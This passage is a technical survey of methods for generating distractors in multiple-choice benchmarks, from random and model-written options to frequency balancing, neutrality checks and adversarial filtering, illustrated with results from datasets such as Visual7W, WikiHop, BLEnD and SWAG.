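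A good distractor would suit both the picture and the question, but Chao and colleagues point out that such an answer is often correct. If a picture shows a train, "train" is the only answer that fits both the picture and the question "What vehicle is pictured?" Suitable distractors are easier to find in text. A manual may mention a dozen lengths of time, only one of which is the time for holding the reset button, so the software can often find distractors of the right type in the same document. For short documents that lack them, mixing distractors from other documents and other questions is a reasonable substitute.

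### Random and "smart" distractors for the same questions

Developers want to follow a model's progress during training, but tests in which the model writes out its answers are slow. Hangya and colleagues therefore converted four such tests to multiple choice and checked whether results on the faster versions tracked results on the originals. They compared random distractors with more plausible ones, using eight open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, each at several stages of training.

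For TriviaQA and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, each question had three random distractors, taken from other questions, and three "smart" ones written by Meta's Llama 3.1. The smart options for the question about capital punishment were Germany, Italy and Poland. For HumanEval, a programming test, the smart distractor was a slightly broken version of the correct program. SQuAD had only the same-passage distractors.

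On TriviaQA, the average correlation between multiple-choice and written-answer scores within each model's training run was 0.86 with random distractors and 0.87 with smart ones. The two kinds of distractor gave equal correlations on GSM8K (0.71) and HumanEval (0.86). Smart distractors had a clearer lead on TriviaQA when the researchers pooled the data from all the models (0.93 against 0.86).

The better type of distractor seemed to depend on model size. Random distractors tracked written answers better for the models with 1 to 2.8 billion parameters, and smart ones did slightly better for the larger models. Hangya and colleagues suggest that weak models give answers unrelated to the question, so even irrelevant options can mislead them, while stronger models make small mistakes that only close distractors can reveal. This is plausible, but the smaller group has only three models and the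 study used a single random draw of distractors. Today's leading models are also far stronger than any of those tested.

The similar correlations don't show that random distractors are as demanding as smart ones, because adding 30 points to every score would leave a correlation unchanged. The test procedure may also have hidden part of the difference in difficulty, because the models never saw the options side by side. The software computed how probable each option was as a continuation of the question and chose the most probable, so a model couldn't compare the four options and eliminate those of the wrong type.

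Chao and colleagues tested a network on the same Visual7W questions with different wrong options. With six random answers added to the original four options, it scored 61.5% when given full information. When the six came from the same picture and from similar questions instead, it scored 45.1%. The difference was larger without the picture, where the network scored 52.3% with the random answers and 31.9% with the chosen ones. Random concepts also made the text questions in *CommonsenseQA* much easier. Random distractors may be good enough for following one model's progress, but the resulting scores overstate how much it knows.

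### Answers to a different question about the same situation

*Social IQa* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019), a test of everyday social reasoning, gets wrong options that fit the situation by asking people a different question about it. Each of the test's 37,588 items has a short situation, a question and three options. In one item, Alex spills food all over the floor. The question is what Alex will want to do next, and the key is "mop up". To get wrong options, the researchers asked paid online workers what Alex needed to do before the spill. The workers answered that Alex had slippery hands or was getting ready to eat, which are good answers to that question but wrong answers to the original one.

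Sap and colleagues call these *question-switching answers*. They concern the same situation as the key and usually have the right form, because the two questions are similar in kind. They also match the key in tone. Sap and colleagues compared how positive and how assertive the words were in each group of answers. Question-switching answers differed from the keys by at most 0.1 standard deviations, while wrong answers that workers wrote deliberately differed more. *Academically intelligent LLMs are not necessarily socially intelligent* (2024) reuses the technique for a test of social intelligence and also reports a difference below 0.1.

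Some of BERT-large's errors show these distractors working as intended. In one item, Remy gives the hotel concierge her account details to check in, and the question is what Remy will want to do next. The model chose "arrive at a hotel", which has already happened, instead of "get the key from Skylar".

Even so, BERT-large scored 45.5% when trained on the options alone, against a chance level of 33.3%. It scored 52.7% when the question was added, and 66.0% when the situation was added too. Taking wrong options from a related question therefore did not make the whole test free of cues. The published items mix these question-switching answers with handwritten ones, so it is unclear from the scores which group made the correct answers easier to guess.

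An answer to a related question can also be correct for the original one. For example, someone who was about to eat before spilling the food may still want to eat afterwards. Sap and colleagues therefore had three workers answer every item, with five more for the items used in evaluation, and dropped items without a majority answer.

### The same question in another country

Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) built *BLEnD*, a test of everyday cultural knowledge, by putting the same 500 questions to people in 16 countries and regions, usually five in each. The correct option is the most frequent answer in the target country, and the three distractors are answers from other countries, with no more than one from each. For example, when asked for the most popular indoor sport, people most often said basketball in the United States, badminton in Indonesia, table tennis in China and chess in Azerbaijan.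 This method produces four options of the same type without using labels or embeddings to match them.

However, people in different countries often give the same answer, so an option taken from another country as a wrong answer may be correct. On the street food question, all five Mexican respondents named tacos, but so did one American respondent, which makes tacos unsuitable as a wrong option for the United States. *BLEnD* therefore uses GPT-4 to block any candidate that resembles an answer from anyone in the target country, not just its top answer. The test also leaves out questions on which no two people in a country agreed.

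This filter can only compare a candidate with the answers of about five people. If none of them mentioned a popular snack, the software may offer it as a wrong answer, just as a gap in a knowledge graph can produce a distractor that is actually correct. The risk is greatest between similar cultures. Answers from Indonesia and West Java, an Indonesian province, were among the most similar in the dataset, and "cilok", a snack of tapioca balls, was at or near the top of both lists for street food.

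*SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to more than 30 combinations of language and culture and added a human check. Local annotators read each generated item and flagged it for removal if more than one option was correct. If every option was wrong, they could suggest a better answer. The check matters because the extended dataset treats "fruit" and "mango" as separate answers, so a filter that removes only identical answers could let both into one item.

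The stem in *BLEnD* can also hint at the correct option. A model that associates tacos with Mexico can pick them for a question about Mexican street food without knowing what people there eat. Multiple-choice scores were higher than short-answer scores, with GPT-4 at 93% on the United States and 94% on the United Kingdom. Myung and colleagues attribute the higher scores to their selection of questions with well-defined answers. Easy associations may also have contributed, and the published comparison does not separate the two. The two formats ranked countries similarly, with a correlation of 0.98 between the average scores in English.

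### Close neighbours are more often true

A random answer from another manual is almost always wrong, but the answer to a similar question may also be correct. For example, the correct answer to "What should the user do if the router loses its connection?" is "restart the router". The most similar question might be "What should the user do if the router is slow?", with the answer "update the firmware". This answer is a tempting distractor because it might also restore a lost connection.

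Tuning the search to make items difficult increases the risk that a distractor is also correct. Alikhani and colleagues chose the weights that gave GPT-4o-mini the lowest accuracy. Accuracy drops when distractors are harder to rule out, but also when more of them are true, so choosing weights this way favors both. They acknowledge that people may still need to discard ambiguous items. Human annotators scored 89% on the test, slightly below OpenAI's o3 at 92%. Some of the annotators' errors must be ordinary mistakes, and some may come from items with two acceptable endings.

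The usual safeguard is a similarity ceiling, above which the software rejects a candidate as too close to the key. Chao and colleagues first removed candidates that contained the key or were part of it, such as "during the daytime" when the key was "daytime". They then measured how close each candidate was to the key in WordNet, a hierarchy of English word meanings, and rejected those that scored 0.9 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. But "lady" and "woman" scored only 0.632, while "cat" and "dog" scored 0.857. Any ceiling low enough to reject "lady" when the key is "woman", and so avoid two right answers, would also reject "dog" when the key is "cat", even though "dog" is a good distractor.

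Better embeddings would help with synonyms like these, but two answers can be close in meaning when only one is correct, as with "1896" and "1897". For this reason, Ousidhoum and colleagues avoid similarity measures when they mark short answers. For example, a croissant for breakfast is close in meaning to cake or bread, but may be the wrong answer for a particular country.

*MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) combines an upper limit on similarity with checks on content, and is a useful example even though it applies them to whole documents instead of answer options. It tests whether models can answer a question about one long document when similar documents surround it. Its 270 questions come with distracting documents that are on the same topic but must not contain the answer. For sources such as manuals and financial reports, Luo and colleagues searched the web and kept documents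 whose similarity to the source, based on their distinctive words, was between about 0.30 and 0.85. This range excludes both irrelevant documents and near-copies.

Every document they kept also had to pass two automatic tests. One is a ceiling on word overlap. If *A* and *B* are the sets of words in the two documents, their overlap is

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|,

and it had to be below 0.45. The other test searches the document for the answer as a whole word or phrase, so that an answer of "Rome" does not match "Romeo". It skips short words and small numbers, which turn up everywhere. In addition, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to answer the question from each candidate's title and abstract alone, and the researchers removed the document if the result matched the right answer.

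People then reviewed 274 items that had passed the filters and flagged 42 (about 15%) for repair because of faults ranging from leaked answers to off-topic documents. GPT-5 mini scored 3 to 4 points lower with the finished similar documents than with random ones of about the same length, while the two other models showed no consistent difference.

Not all of these tests work on answer options, because word overlap is unreliable for texts of only a few words. "Hold for ten seconds" and "hold for 30 seconds" share three of their five distinct words, an overlap of 0.6, so the ceiling would reject a good distractor. "Ten seconds" and "a sixth of a minute" share no words, so the ceiling would allow a second right answer. The ceiling works better on the longer texts from which the options come. A sampler can use it to skip near-duplicates of the target document, such as the manual for last year's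 version of the same router, because answers from that manual are likely to be true of both versions.

The search for the answer also has to change. *MUDDLE* rejects a distracting document that contains the key, whereas a candidate wrong option should be rejected if it is itself a correct answer. An option that appears in the target document need not be rejected for that reason, since a reading test needs distractors that occur there.

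The language-model check is the easiest to adapt. As with distractors from a knowledge graph, a model judges whether each candidate would be an acceptable answer, but here it also has the target document, so its judgements are more reliable on obscure subjects. If the model accepts the candidate or gives an uncertain judgement, the sampler moves to the next neighbour. If the sampler skips many neighbours for one stem, the question probably has several right answers and needs narrower wording.

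## Wrong options chosen by how often they occur

Besides ranking candidates by meaning with embeddings, a generator can rank them by how often they occur in the source, in the list of right answers or in a large collection of text. Counting takes little compute and needs no labels. Some generators put the dataset's most common answers into every item, because common answers attract guesses. Some match the wrong options to the right answer in frequency, so that the right answer doesn't stand out. Others write questions about a document's topic, where the right answer is a term frequent in that document and the wrong options are terms frequent elsewhere.

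### Popular answers in every item

*VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015), a test of questions about pictures, uses popular answers as wrong options. Each question has 18 options. The correct one is the most common answer from ten people who saw the picture, and about three are guesses by people who saw only the question. Ten more are the most popular answers in the whole dataset: "yes", "no", "1", "2", "3", "4", "white", "red", "blue" and "green". The rest are correct answers to other questions chosen at random.

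If "yes" and "no" appeared only with yes-or-no questions, an algorithm could work out the type of question from the options. Including these popular answers in every list prevents this. Popular answers are also sensible wrong options for a question about a colour or a small number, but they are useless for a question about an animal, and the random options are often no better. *Proposing Plausible Answers for Open-ended Visual Question Answering* (2016) gives an example in which "3", "no", "toothpaste and toothbrush", "robin", "no idea" and "red" are all on the same list.

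The trouble is that popular answers are popular because they are often right. About 38% of the answers in the dataset are to yes-or-no questions, and 59% of those are "yes", so "yes" makes up about 23% of all answers. A program that always chose it scored 29.7%, while one option in 18 is only 5.6%. (The score is higher than 23% because an option earns a third of a mark for each person who gave that answer, up to a full mark, so "yes" can earn something even when most people said "no".)

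For other popular answers, the cue suggests that the option is wrong. Numbers are about 12% of answers, and "2" is 26% of those, so "2" is the right answer to about 3% of questions, even though it is on every list of options. A test-taker who can't see the question would do better to avoid it.

The answer "yes" does not fully explain the network's score. When Chao and colleagues removed the yes-or-no questions and trained the network on the original options alone, it still scored 28.8%.

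### Counting keys and distractors across a set

A generator that ignores frequency also produces frequency cues. Suppose it writes 100 four-option questions about scientists' birthplaces, with Paris as the correct answer in 40, and draws each question's three wrong options at random from the other 19 cities. Paris has a 3/19 chance of being a wrong option in each of the remaining 60 questions, so it is one about 9.5 times. It therefore appears in about 49.5 questions and is the correct answer in 81% of them.

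A test-taker who picks Paris whenever it is there, and guesses otherwise, gets all 40 Paris items right and a quarter of the 50.5 items without Paris:

40 + 50.5/4 ≈ 53.

That is a score of 53%, compared with 25% by chance, without knowing anything about any scientist. A reviewer who read the items one by one would find nothing wrong with them.

The test-taker needs a reason to pick Paris. A model trained on similar items and their answers will learn to pick it. A test-taker who sees the whole set at once might notice that Paris appears in about 49 items and each other city in about 18. Evaluators usually give language models one item at a time without answers, so a model can't count how often each city appears, but it may still favour Paris because many scientists were born there. The cue therefore makes the 53% possible, but a particular model may gain much less from it.

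For the presence of a value to carry no information, it has to be the key in exactly 1/*k* of the items in which it appears. If it is the key in *n* items and a distractor in *m*, then

*n* / (*n* + *m*) = 1/*k*, so *m* = (*k* − 1)*n*.

In a four-option test, the *neutral condition* requires each city to be a distractor three times for every time it is the correct answer. If Paris is the correct answer in 40 of 100 items, it would have to be a distractor 120 times, but it can be one in only the other 60 items.

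In general, a value that is the key in *n* of *N* items can be a distractor in only the other *N* − *n*. The condition therefore requires (*k* − 1)*n* ≤ *N* − *n*, or *n* ≤ *N*/*k*. Once a value is the key in more than 1/*k* of the items, no choice of distractors can make it neutral. The software can do no better than put Paris into all 60 other items, and a test-taker who always picks Paris then scores 40%. Improving on that requires dropping some of the items with Paris as the key. If 20 were dropped, Paris would be the key in 20 of the remaining 80 items, and it would be neutral if it appeared as a distractor in the other 60.

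Chao and colleagues call this principle neutrality, and they found that Visual7W violates it. The 69,817 training questions have 19,503 different right answers, each of which is the key 3.6 times on average. With four options, each should be a distractor 10.7 times, but the average was 7.2. To see how much this gives away, they scored every option by

*t* / (*t* + *d*/3),

where *t* is the number of times it was the key in the training questions and *d* the number of times it was a distractor. A neutral option scores 0.5, and so, by definition, does one that never appeared in training. Choosing the option with the highest score was right on 48.7% of the test questions, so this simple count could account for most of the network's 52.9% with the options alone.

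A sampler can come close to neutrality by drawing distractors in proportion to how often each value is a key. A value that is the key in *n* of *N* items then makes up about *n*/*N* of the (*k* − 1)*N* distractors, so it appears about (*k* − 1)*n* times, as the condition requires. The match is only approximate because an item's distractors can't include its key or repeat, and a very common value appears much less often than required. In the birthplace test, this sampling would put Paris in about 49 of the 60 other items and lower the score from picking Paris to about 43%.

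Chao and colleagues added six random answers to each Visual7W question and tried both ways of sampling them. Given only the options, the network scored 39.6% with uniform sampling and 11.6% with proportional sampling, against a chance level of 10%, so balancing the counts removed one cue almost completely. The network still scored 50.3% when it was also given the question, because most of the random answers didn't fit.

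A more general version of the neutral condition appears in work on other language tests. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that in a test of language understanding no single feature should carry information about the right label. The word "amazing" is more common in positive film reviews than in negative ones, but a test in which the word alone predicts the answer partly measures how people write reviews. They propose a statistical check that also works for options. If a value is the key in a share *p̂* of its *n* appearances, the check computes

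*z* = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*),

with *p*₀ = 1/*k*. For Paris in the uniformly sampled set, *z* is about 9, far beyond anything luck would produce. Each of the other 19 cities is the key in about 17% of its 18 or so appearances, which gives a *z* of about −0.8, and no test could tell that from chance. An evaluator who checks thousands of values should also raise the threshold, since some will look unbalanced by luck. Gardner and colleagues did this for the 28,000 different words in SNLI, a set of sentence pairs with three possible labels.

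The check flagged even ordinary words such as "for", "to" and "there". These are weak cues, but models trained on SNLI had learned them. Given a single word as input, they assigned the associated label a probability 8 to 15 points higher for words with high *z* than for words with low *z*. A larger dataset would not have helped. Gardner and colleagues show that when people or programs produce examples with a constant bias, adding more examples doesn't reduce the bias and only makes it easier to detect.

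A question set can still contain such cues even when the counts for each single value are balanced. For example, Paris could have balanced counts overall but be the correct answer whenever Lyon is also an option, or be correct too often in questions about birthplaces and too rarely in questions about workplaces.

### WikiHop's frequent answers and telltale documents

In *Constructing Datasets for Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Across Documents*, Welbl, Stenetorp and Riedel (2017) report both unbalanced answers and a less obvious frequency cue in WikiHop, a reading test that software built from Wikipedia and Wikidata. Each item has a query such as (Hanging Gardens of Mumbai, country, ?), a set of Wikipedia passages and an average of about 20 possible answers. To choose these options, the software starts from the article about the subject, follows links through up to three articles and collects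 the entities of the right type that it finds along the way. Random guessing scores 11.5%.

The answer to most of the questions about countries was the United States. The researchers removed items until no answer made up more than 0.1% of the dataset, and left out all articles about the United States.

The other cue was which documents came with the question. If the article on London was among them, the answer was probably the United Kingdom, whatever the question. To measure this, the researchers took each pair of a document and an option and counted the training items that included the document and had that option as the key. A program that chose the option with the highest count for any of the supplied documents was right 74.6% of the time, without reading the question or the documents' text. The researchers then discarded every item that contained a pair with a count above 20. The program's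 accuracy fell to 36.7%, and the training set shrank from 527,773 items to 43,738.

These corrections did much less to reduce the advantage of guessing frequent answers. A program that chose whichever option had most often been right for the relation in the query scored 41.2% before the filtering and 38.8% after it. WikiHop has 277 kinds of query, so an answer can stay under the 0.1% limit for the whole dataset and still dominate one kind. The limit also applies only to keys, so it allows an answer that is right ten times and almost never appears as a wrong option, even though seeing that answer among the options strongly suggests it is correct.

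Welbl and colleagues also made a masked version of the test, which replaces every option with one of 100 random placeholders, both in the list and in the passages. For example, a sentence might read "Mumbai is the most populous city in MASK7". India gets a different placeholder in the next item, so counts from earlier items don't help. Choosing the most frequent answer for the relation scored 12.0% on the masked version, about the same as a random guess. BiDAF, a reading system of the time, improved from 42.9% on the unmasked version to 54.5% on the masked one, so the masked items were still answerable.

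Masking was more valuable for MedHop, a companion test about drugs that interact. Aspirin interacts with 743 other drugs in the source database and isotretinoin with 34, so some answers are bound to be more common. MedHop has only 1,620 training items, too few for the researchers to discard any. Choosing the most frequent answer scored 58.4% without masking and 10.4% with it. Masking works only when the test supplies the text, because a model can't answer from memory where Becquerel was born if the options are placeholders such as MASK7 and MASK31.

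A trained model can also extract more from the options than simple counts suggest. In *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, Chen and Durrett (2019) trained a small network on the corrected, unmasked WikiHop, giving it the query and the options but no passages. It scored 59.7%, compared with 56.0% for one published system that read the passages and 64.8% for the best. Chen and Durrett suggest that the network learned which options suit the query. For example, one item asks for a person's employer, and only one option, a university in Mexico, could employ anyone. An evaluator who checks only the most frequent answer, and finds 38.8%, would miss much of the problem.

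### Terms that are frequent in one document

Frequency can also be the subject of the question. To test whether a model has absorbed a manual or a user's chat history, an evaluator can ask which of four terms the text discusses most. The key should be a term typical of the target document, and the distractors should be terms typical of other documents.

A usual score for this is a smoothed log-ratio. If a term occurs *a* times among the *A* words of the target document and *b* times among the *B* words of all the others, its score is

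*s* = ln[(*a* + α)/(*A* + 2α)] − ln[(*b* + α)/(*B* + 2α)].

The score is positive for terms that are relatively more frequent in the target and negative for terms that are more frequent elsewhere. The constant α, often 0.5, keeps the formula from failing when a count is zero. Suppose the target is a router manual of 1,000 words and the collection has nine other manuals with 9,000 words in total. With α = 0.5, some terms might score as follows:

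| Term | Count in the router manual | Count in the other manuals | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| antenna | 8 | 0 | 5.0 |
| button | 15 | 100 | 0.3 |
| charger | 0 | 36 | −2.1 |
| battery | 0 | 60 | −2.6 |
| screen | 0 | 70 | −2.8 |

If the software takes the highest score for the key and the three lowest for the distractors, the options are "antenna", "charger", "battery" and "screen". All three distractors are false, since none of them occurs in the router manual. But they appear in manuals for many kinds of devices, while "antenna" is specific to one. A test-taker who has never seen the manual can therefore answer correctly by picking the least common word. This strategy works on nearly every item made this way, because the method tends to select keys that are rare in the rest of the collection and distractors that are common there.

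Small counts add to the problem. A term that occurs once in the target and nowhere else scores 3.3, while one that occurs 15 times in the target and ten times elsewhere scores only 2.6, although the manual covers the second term more. Raising α to 5 reverses their order (2.4 and 2.5). A minimum count in the target document would also keep words that occur only once from becoming keys.

The remedy for generic distractors predates today's language models. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) tested whether the output of topic models makes sense to people. A topic model is a program that sorts the vocabulary of a text collection into topics, each with a probability for every word. In the paper's *word intrusion* task, a person sees the five most probable words of one topic and an intruder, in random order, and has to find the intruder. In "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig,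 cow", "apple" is easy to identify as the intruder.

The intruder must have a low probability in the topic, or it might belong there. Most words that meet this requirement are rare everywhere, however, and people could pick them out for that reason alone. Chang and colleagues therefore also required the intruder to have a high probability in some other topic. In the router example, the same rule would take distractors from the words most typical of other single manuals, such as "descaling" from the coffee machine's, "tripod" from the camera's and "drum" from the washing machine's. If each occurs seven to ten times in its own manual and hardly anywhere else, "antenna" no longer stands out as the rare word. (The stem must not mention that the manual is for a router, of course.)

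Chang and colleagues also had the opposite problem. People were worst at finding intruders in the topics of the model that usually predicted unseen text best. One explanation they offer is that this model finds closely related topics, so an intruder from one can fit quite well into another. In the same way, a distractor from the manual for a similar router could fit the question quite well.

### How much text concerns each option

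Word counts are a rough way to match distractors to the key on frequency, because "flu" and "influenza" are the same illness, while a "cone" can be a cell in the eye or a marker on a road. Zotos and colleagues instead use embeddings to estimate *corpus prevalence*, their term for how much of a text collection concerns one option compared with the item's other options. They combine an item's options into a single search query, without the stem, and retrieve the five passages closest to it in meaning. Each passage counts towards the option it most resembles. If three of the five are closest to Paris, the prevalence of Paris in that item is 0.6.

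They applied the method to two private sets of university exam questions and to SciQ, a public set of school science questions. The biopsychology exam has 319 items with three options and 278 with four, and the immunopharmacology exam has 489 with four. They used the 1,000 test items from SciQ, except for 61 whose options were numbers or named no clear concept. They also had five language models write new distractors for all the items, using a short prompt that gave the stem and the key. The table below shows how often the most prevalent option in Wikipedia was the key, in percentage points above or below chance.

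| Writer of the distractors | Biopsychology, 3 options | Biopsychology, 4 options | Immunopharmacology | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | +0.9 | +5.9 | +2.4 | +9.0 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | +4.0 | +5.9 | +11.2 | +13.7 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | +2.1 | +0.2 | +3.8 | +13.0 |
| Qwen3, 80 billion | +8.7 | +13.5 | −0.5 | +14.0 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | −2.0 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −4.6 |
| GPT-OSS, 120 billion | −0.1 | +0.9 | +1.2 | −5.6 |

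With human-written distractors, picking the most prevalent option gained between 0.9 and 9.0 points. The standard error is about 2.6 points for each biopsychology set, 2 for immunopharmacology and 1.4 for SciQ, so only the SciQ gain is far larger than luck could produce. The percentages also depend on how ties are treated, since two options would tie for first place in about 35% of items if the five passages fell at random among four options. By a steadier measure, the average share of passages, the keys were more prevalent than the human-written distractors in all four sets, and the evidence was convincing in all but the three-option set.

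SciQ's gain may be larger because of who wrote the questions. Paid online workers, most of them not experts in the subject, wrote SciQ's distractors and could also accept suggestions from a small program. University teachers wrote the exam questions.

Results for language models vary by model family. In most cases, distractors from the Qwen models made the key at least as easy to identify by prevalence as human-written ones did, and the larger Qwen models were no more reliable than the smallest. Distractors from Gemma and GPT-OSS gave no consistent cue on the exams. On SciQ they tended to be more prevalent than the key, but this is a weak cue. A test-taker who avoided the most prevalent option in the GPT-OSS version and guessed among the other three would score only about 27%.

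The choice of text collection mattered more than its size. Zotos and colleagues found the same pattern in textbooks on each subject, though these contain only 542 to 3,828 passages. They found no consistent difference in BEIR, a collection of 50.5 million passages that includes news, forum threads and articles on investment. They attribute this to BEIR having too little specialised text on these subjects. An evaluator who checks a medical test against general web text may therefore miss a cue that is plain in medical text.

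Part of the measured prevalence could come from how the distractors were written. People often write distractors by varying the key, which can leave the key closest in meaning to the options as a group. A search for all the options together would then find passages that resemble the key, even if no more text existed about it than about the others. Searching for each option separately would help show how large this effect is.

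Asking reviewers which option looks familiar is not a substitute for measuring prevalence. Zotos and colleagues showed 106 English speakers only the options and asked which term the most people would recognise. All 16 correlations between judged recognition and prevalence were negative. Most were close to zero, and the strongest was −0.28, for the three-option biopsychology items. The researchers suggest that people seldom write about what everyone already knows, and cite a finding that "green banana" is far more common in books than "yellow banana". The participants were also not students of these subjects, and may have known "cone" only as a traffic cone.

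Students don't seem to have benefited from the cue. In both exams, the prevalence of the key without the stem did not reliably correlate with the share of students who answered correctly. Language models provide more direct evidence that popularity affects answers. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) measures popularity by Wikipedia page views and reports that models pick well-known wrong options over less-known right ones. In one item, DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose Marguerite of Valois, the most popular wrong option, over the key, Marie de' Medici, who was about a third as popular. Correcting for this tendency raised the accuracy of all 22 models on all four datasets, in one case by 54.1 points.

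A famous wrong option can therefore draw a model away from an answer it might otherwise get right, and by the same reasoning a model can pick a famous correct answer without knowing the fact. A test will overstate what models know if most of its correct answers are famous, and understate it if its wrong options are famous. Matching the options on popularity reduces both errors, but options that match on page views may not match on corpus prevalence, and vice versa.

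The obvious way to match options by frequency creates a new clue to the correct answer. Suppose the software ranks all the cities by frequency and picks the one just above the correct answer, the one just below it, and the next closest on either side. The correct answer is then always the second or third most common of the four options, so a test-taker who rules out the most and least common and guesses between the other two scores 50% on average.

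To avoid this, the software can divide the ranking into groups before it chooses any keys, then take all of an item's options from the group that contains its key. If the cities in a group are the key equally often, the key is as likely to be the most common option as the least common. With groups of four, each city is a distractor three times for every time it is the key, which satisfies the neutral condition exactly. The options become repetitive because the same four cities always appear together. Larger groups give more variety and keep the balance on average. Paris still needs separate treatment because it would be the key 40 times, while the other three cities in its group would each be the key about three times. The evaluator would have to discard most of the Paris items or accept that Paris is the best guess whenever it appears.

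## Wrong options written by language models

Some questions have no existing list of wrong answers to draw from. If the key is a sentence about why a machine overheats, a table column or a list of frequent terms won't contain three good alternatives. A language model can write them, usually in fluent prose that suits the stem. But the options may look different from a key that someone else wrote, and some of them may be true.

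### Prompting a model with the stem and the key

The simplest method is to request all the wrong options from a language model in a single prompt. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) used this method to turn three sets of mathematics problems into multiple choice. The prompt contains the problem, the correct answer and sometimes a worked solution. GPT-4.1 is instructed to think about misleading answers first, then print four plausible but incorrect options, one per line, in a format similar to that of the correct answer.

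Good examples in the prompt improve the results. In *Beyond Fine-Tuning*, Alhazmi, Sheng and Zhang (2026) computed an embedding of each new question and its answer, found the five most similar items in a training set and showed them to GPT-3.5 with their human-written distractors. On MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams, they scored the output from 0 to 100 on how closely it matched the exam writers' distractors. The score was 7.8 without examples, 11.9 with random examples and 15.1 with similar ones. It fell to 3.6 when the examples left out their correct answers. Even 15.1 is low, but a distractor can be good without matching one the exam writers chose.

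The researchers also added a rationale to each example, explaining why its answer is right and its distractors are wrong. Human raters did not find the resulting distractors more misleading. They rated their difficulty at 3.15 out of 5, compared with 3.51 without rationales and 3.28 for the human-written originals. The raters judged only 30 questions, so these differences are uncertain.

In mathematics, *Exploring Automated Distractor Generation for Math Multiple-choice Questions via Large Language Models* (2024) also got its best results by putting examples in the prompt. Its distractors were nearly as mathematically valid as human-written ones, but they did not necessarily reflect the mistakes students make. This is a drawback in a school test, but in a test of language models, the mistakes that matter are the ones models make, which may differ from students' mistakes. Zotos and colleagues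 note that researchers have seldom checked model-based judgements of distractors against data from students.

### Fine-tuning a distractor writer

*DiVERT* (2024) uses three models to write wrong options for mathematics questions. One proposes an error that someone might make on the question, another writes the wrong answer that the error leads to, and the third infers the error from a wrong answer. For the sum 1/2 + 1/3, the error might be adding the numerators and the denominators separately, which gives 2/5.

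Byun and Choi (2025), in *D-GEN*, fine-tuned two of Meta's Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, to write distractors for any subject. They trained the models on 99,800 multiple-choice questions, mostly from school exams and science tests. Each model receives a question with its correct answer and learns to produce the list of wrong options. Software then checks that there are three distractors, all different from one another and from the correct answer, but not that they are false, and has the model generate new ones until the list passes.

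To test the larger model, Byun and Choi replaced all the distractors in MMLU, a widely used four-option test covering 57 subjects. They ran 21 language models on both versions, each with and without worked examples in the prompt. The models ranked almost identically on the two versions (rank correlation 0.99), but their accuracy averaged about five points lower with the new distractors.

The wide range of scores on the original test, from about 24% to 80%, makes the correlation less impressive. Models that differ so much would probably rank similarly with almost any reasonable distractors.

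Byun and Choi also compared how uncertain three strong models were. If a model gives option *i* the probability *p*ᵢ, its uncertainty is the entropy

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ,

which is 0 when the model is sure of one option and 2 when it finds all four equally likely. Average entropy was similar for the old and new distractors. In only one of 12 comparisons was the difference statistically significant. Tempting distractors raise entropy, but so does a second correct answer, so this measure can't tell them apart.

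For other kinds of task, people rated the distractors from 1 to 5 on how clearly incorrect they were. The average was 5.00 for mathematics and 4.81 for reading comprehension, but only 3.76 for everyday reasoning. One of the everyday questions asks for a plausible effect of a student forgetting to do her assignment. The key is "She made up an excuse", but two of the distractors, "She got in trouble" and "She did not turn in her homework", are at least as plausible.

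The model also does poorly when the correct answer is "all of these", because the other options must then be true, and it has learned to write false ones.

### Collecting mistakes that models actually make

An evaluator can have models attempt the question and use their mistakes as wrong options, rather than asking a model to invent them. *Multiple-Choice Questions are Efficient and Robust LLM Evaluators* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) does this for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with wrong answers from 60 open models. Scores on the multiple-choice version correlated strongly with scores on the original and varied little with the choice of wrong answers. The multiple-choice version was also up to 30 times faster to run.

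*Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) uses a similar procedure to convert the same problems. The software collects a model's incorrect answers, puts them into a standard form so that "$1,200.00" and "1200" count as one answer, and uses the three most frequent as distractors.

Suppose a baker fills four trays with 12 rolls each and sells 30, and the model must work out how many are left. The answer is 18. Stopping after the multiplication gives 48, and adding the 30 instead of subtracting it gives 78. These are better distractors than arbitrary numbers such as 23 because each one reveals a particular mistake.

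Using models' mistakes as distractors works best when the answers are numbers, because software can easily check whether two numbers differ. With free text, a "wrong" answer may be the correct one worded differently. If the answer key is wrong, the most frequent "mistake" is probably the true answer, and the software will include it among the distractors. On easy problems, strong models may not produce three different wrong answers.

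The choice of models that supply the wrong options also affects fairness. If the distractors come from one model's mistakes, that model's usual wrong answer will be among the options, while another model's may be missing, which gives the second model a reason to reconsider. Collecting mistakes from many models reduces this problem.

### Adversarial filtering

Adversarial filtering generates far more wrong options than needed and keeps the ones that a classifier can't distinguish from the key. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) introduced the method in *SWAG*, a test of 113,000 items about everyday events. Each item gives the start of a video's caption and four possible endings. In one item, a woman on stage takes a seat at the piano. The key, "nervously sets her fingers on the keys", comes from the real caption, and a small language model wrote the other endings.

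Write *x*ᵢ⁺ for the real ending of opening *i*, *x*ᵢⱼ⁻ for its generated endings and *f* for the classifier's score, which is higher for endings that look real. The procedure is as follows:

1. The language model writes 1,023 different endings for each opening, and the software assigns nine of them to the item.
2. The software splits the items at random and trains the classifier on 80% of them to tell real endings from generated ones.
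3. In the other 20%, it finds the easy endings, those for which *f*(*x*ᵢ⁺) > *f*(*x*ᵢⱼ⁻).
4. It replaces two easy endings per item with unused ones that have higher scores.
5. It makes a new random split and repeats the process until the classifier stops getting worse.

The classifier combined four small models that used only stylistic features, such as length, common words and how predictable the ending was. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. Paid online workers then compared each real ending with five of the surviving generated ones. They ranked the real ending first or second in 73.7% of cases, and the researchers kept those items. The workers also called a third of the generated endings "likely".

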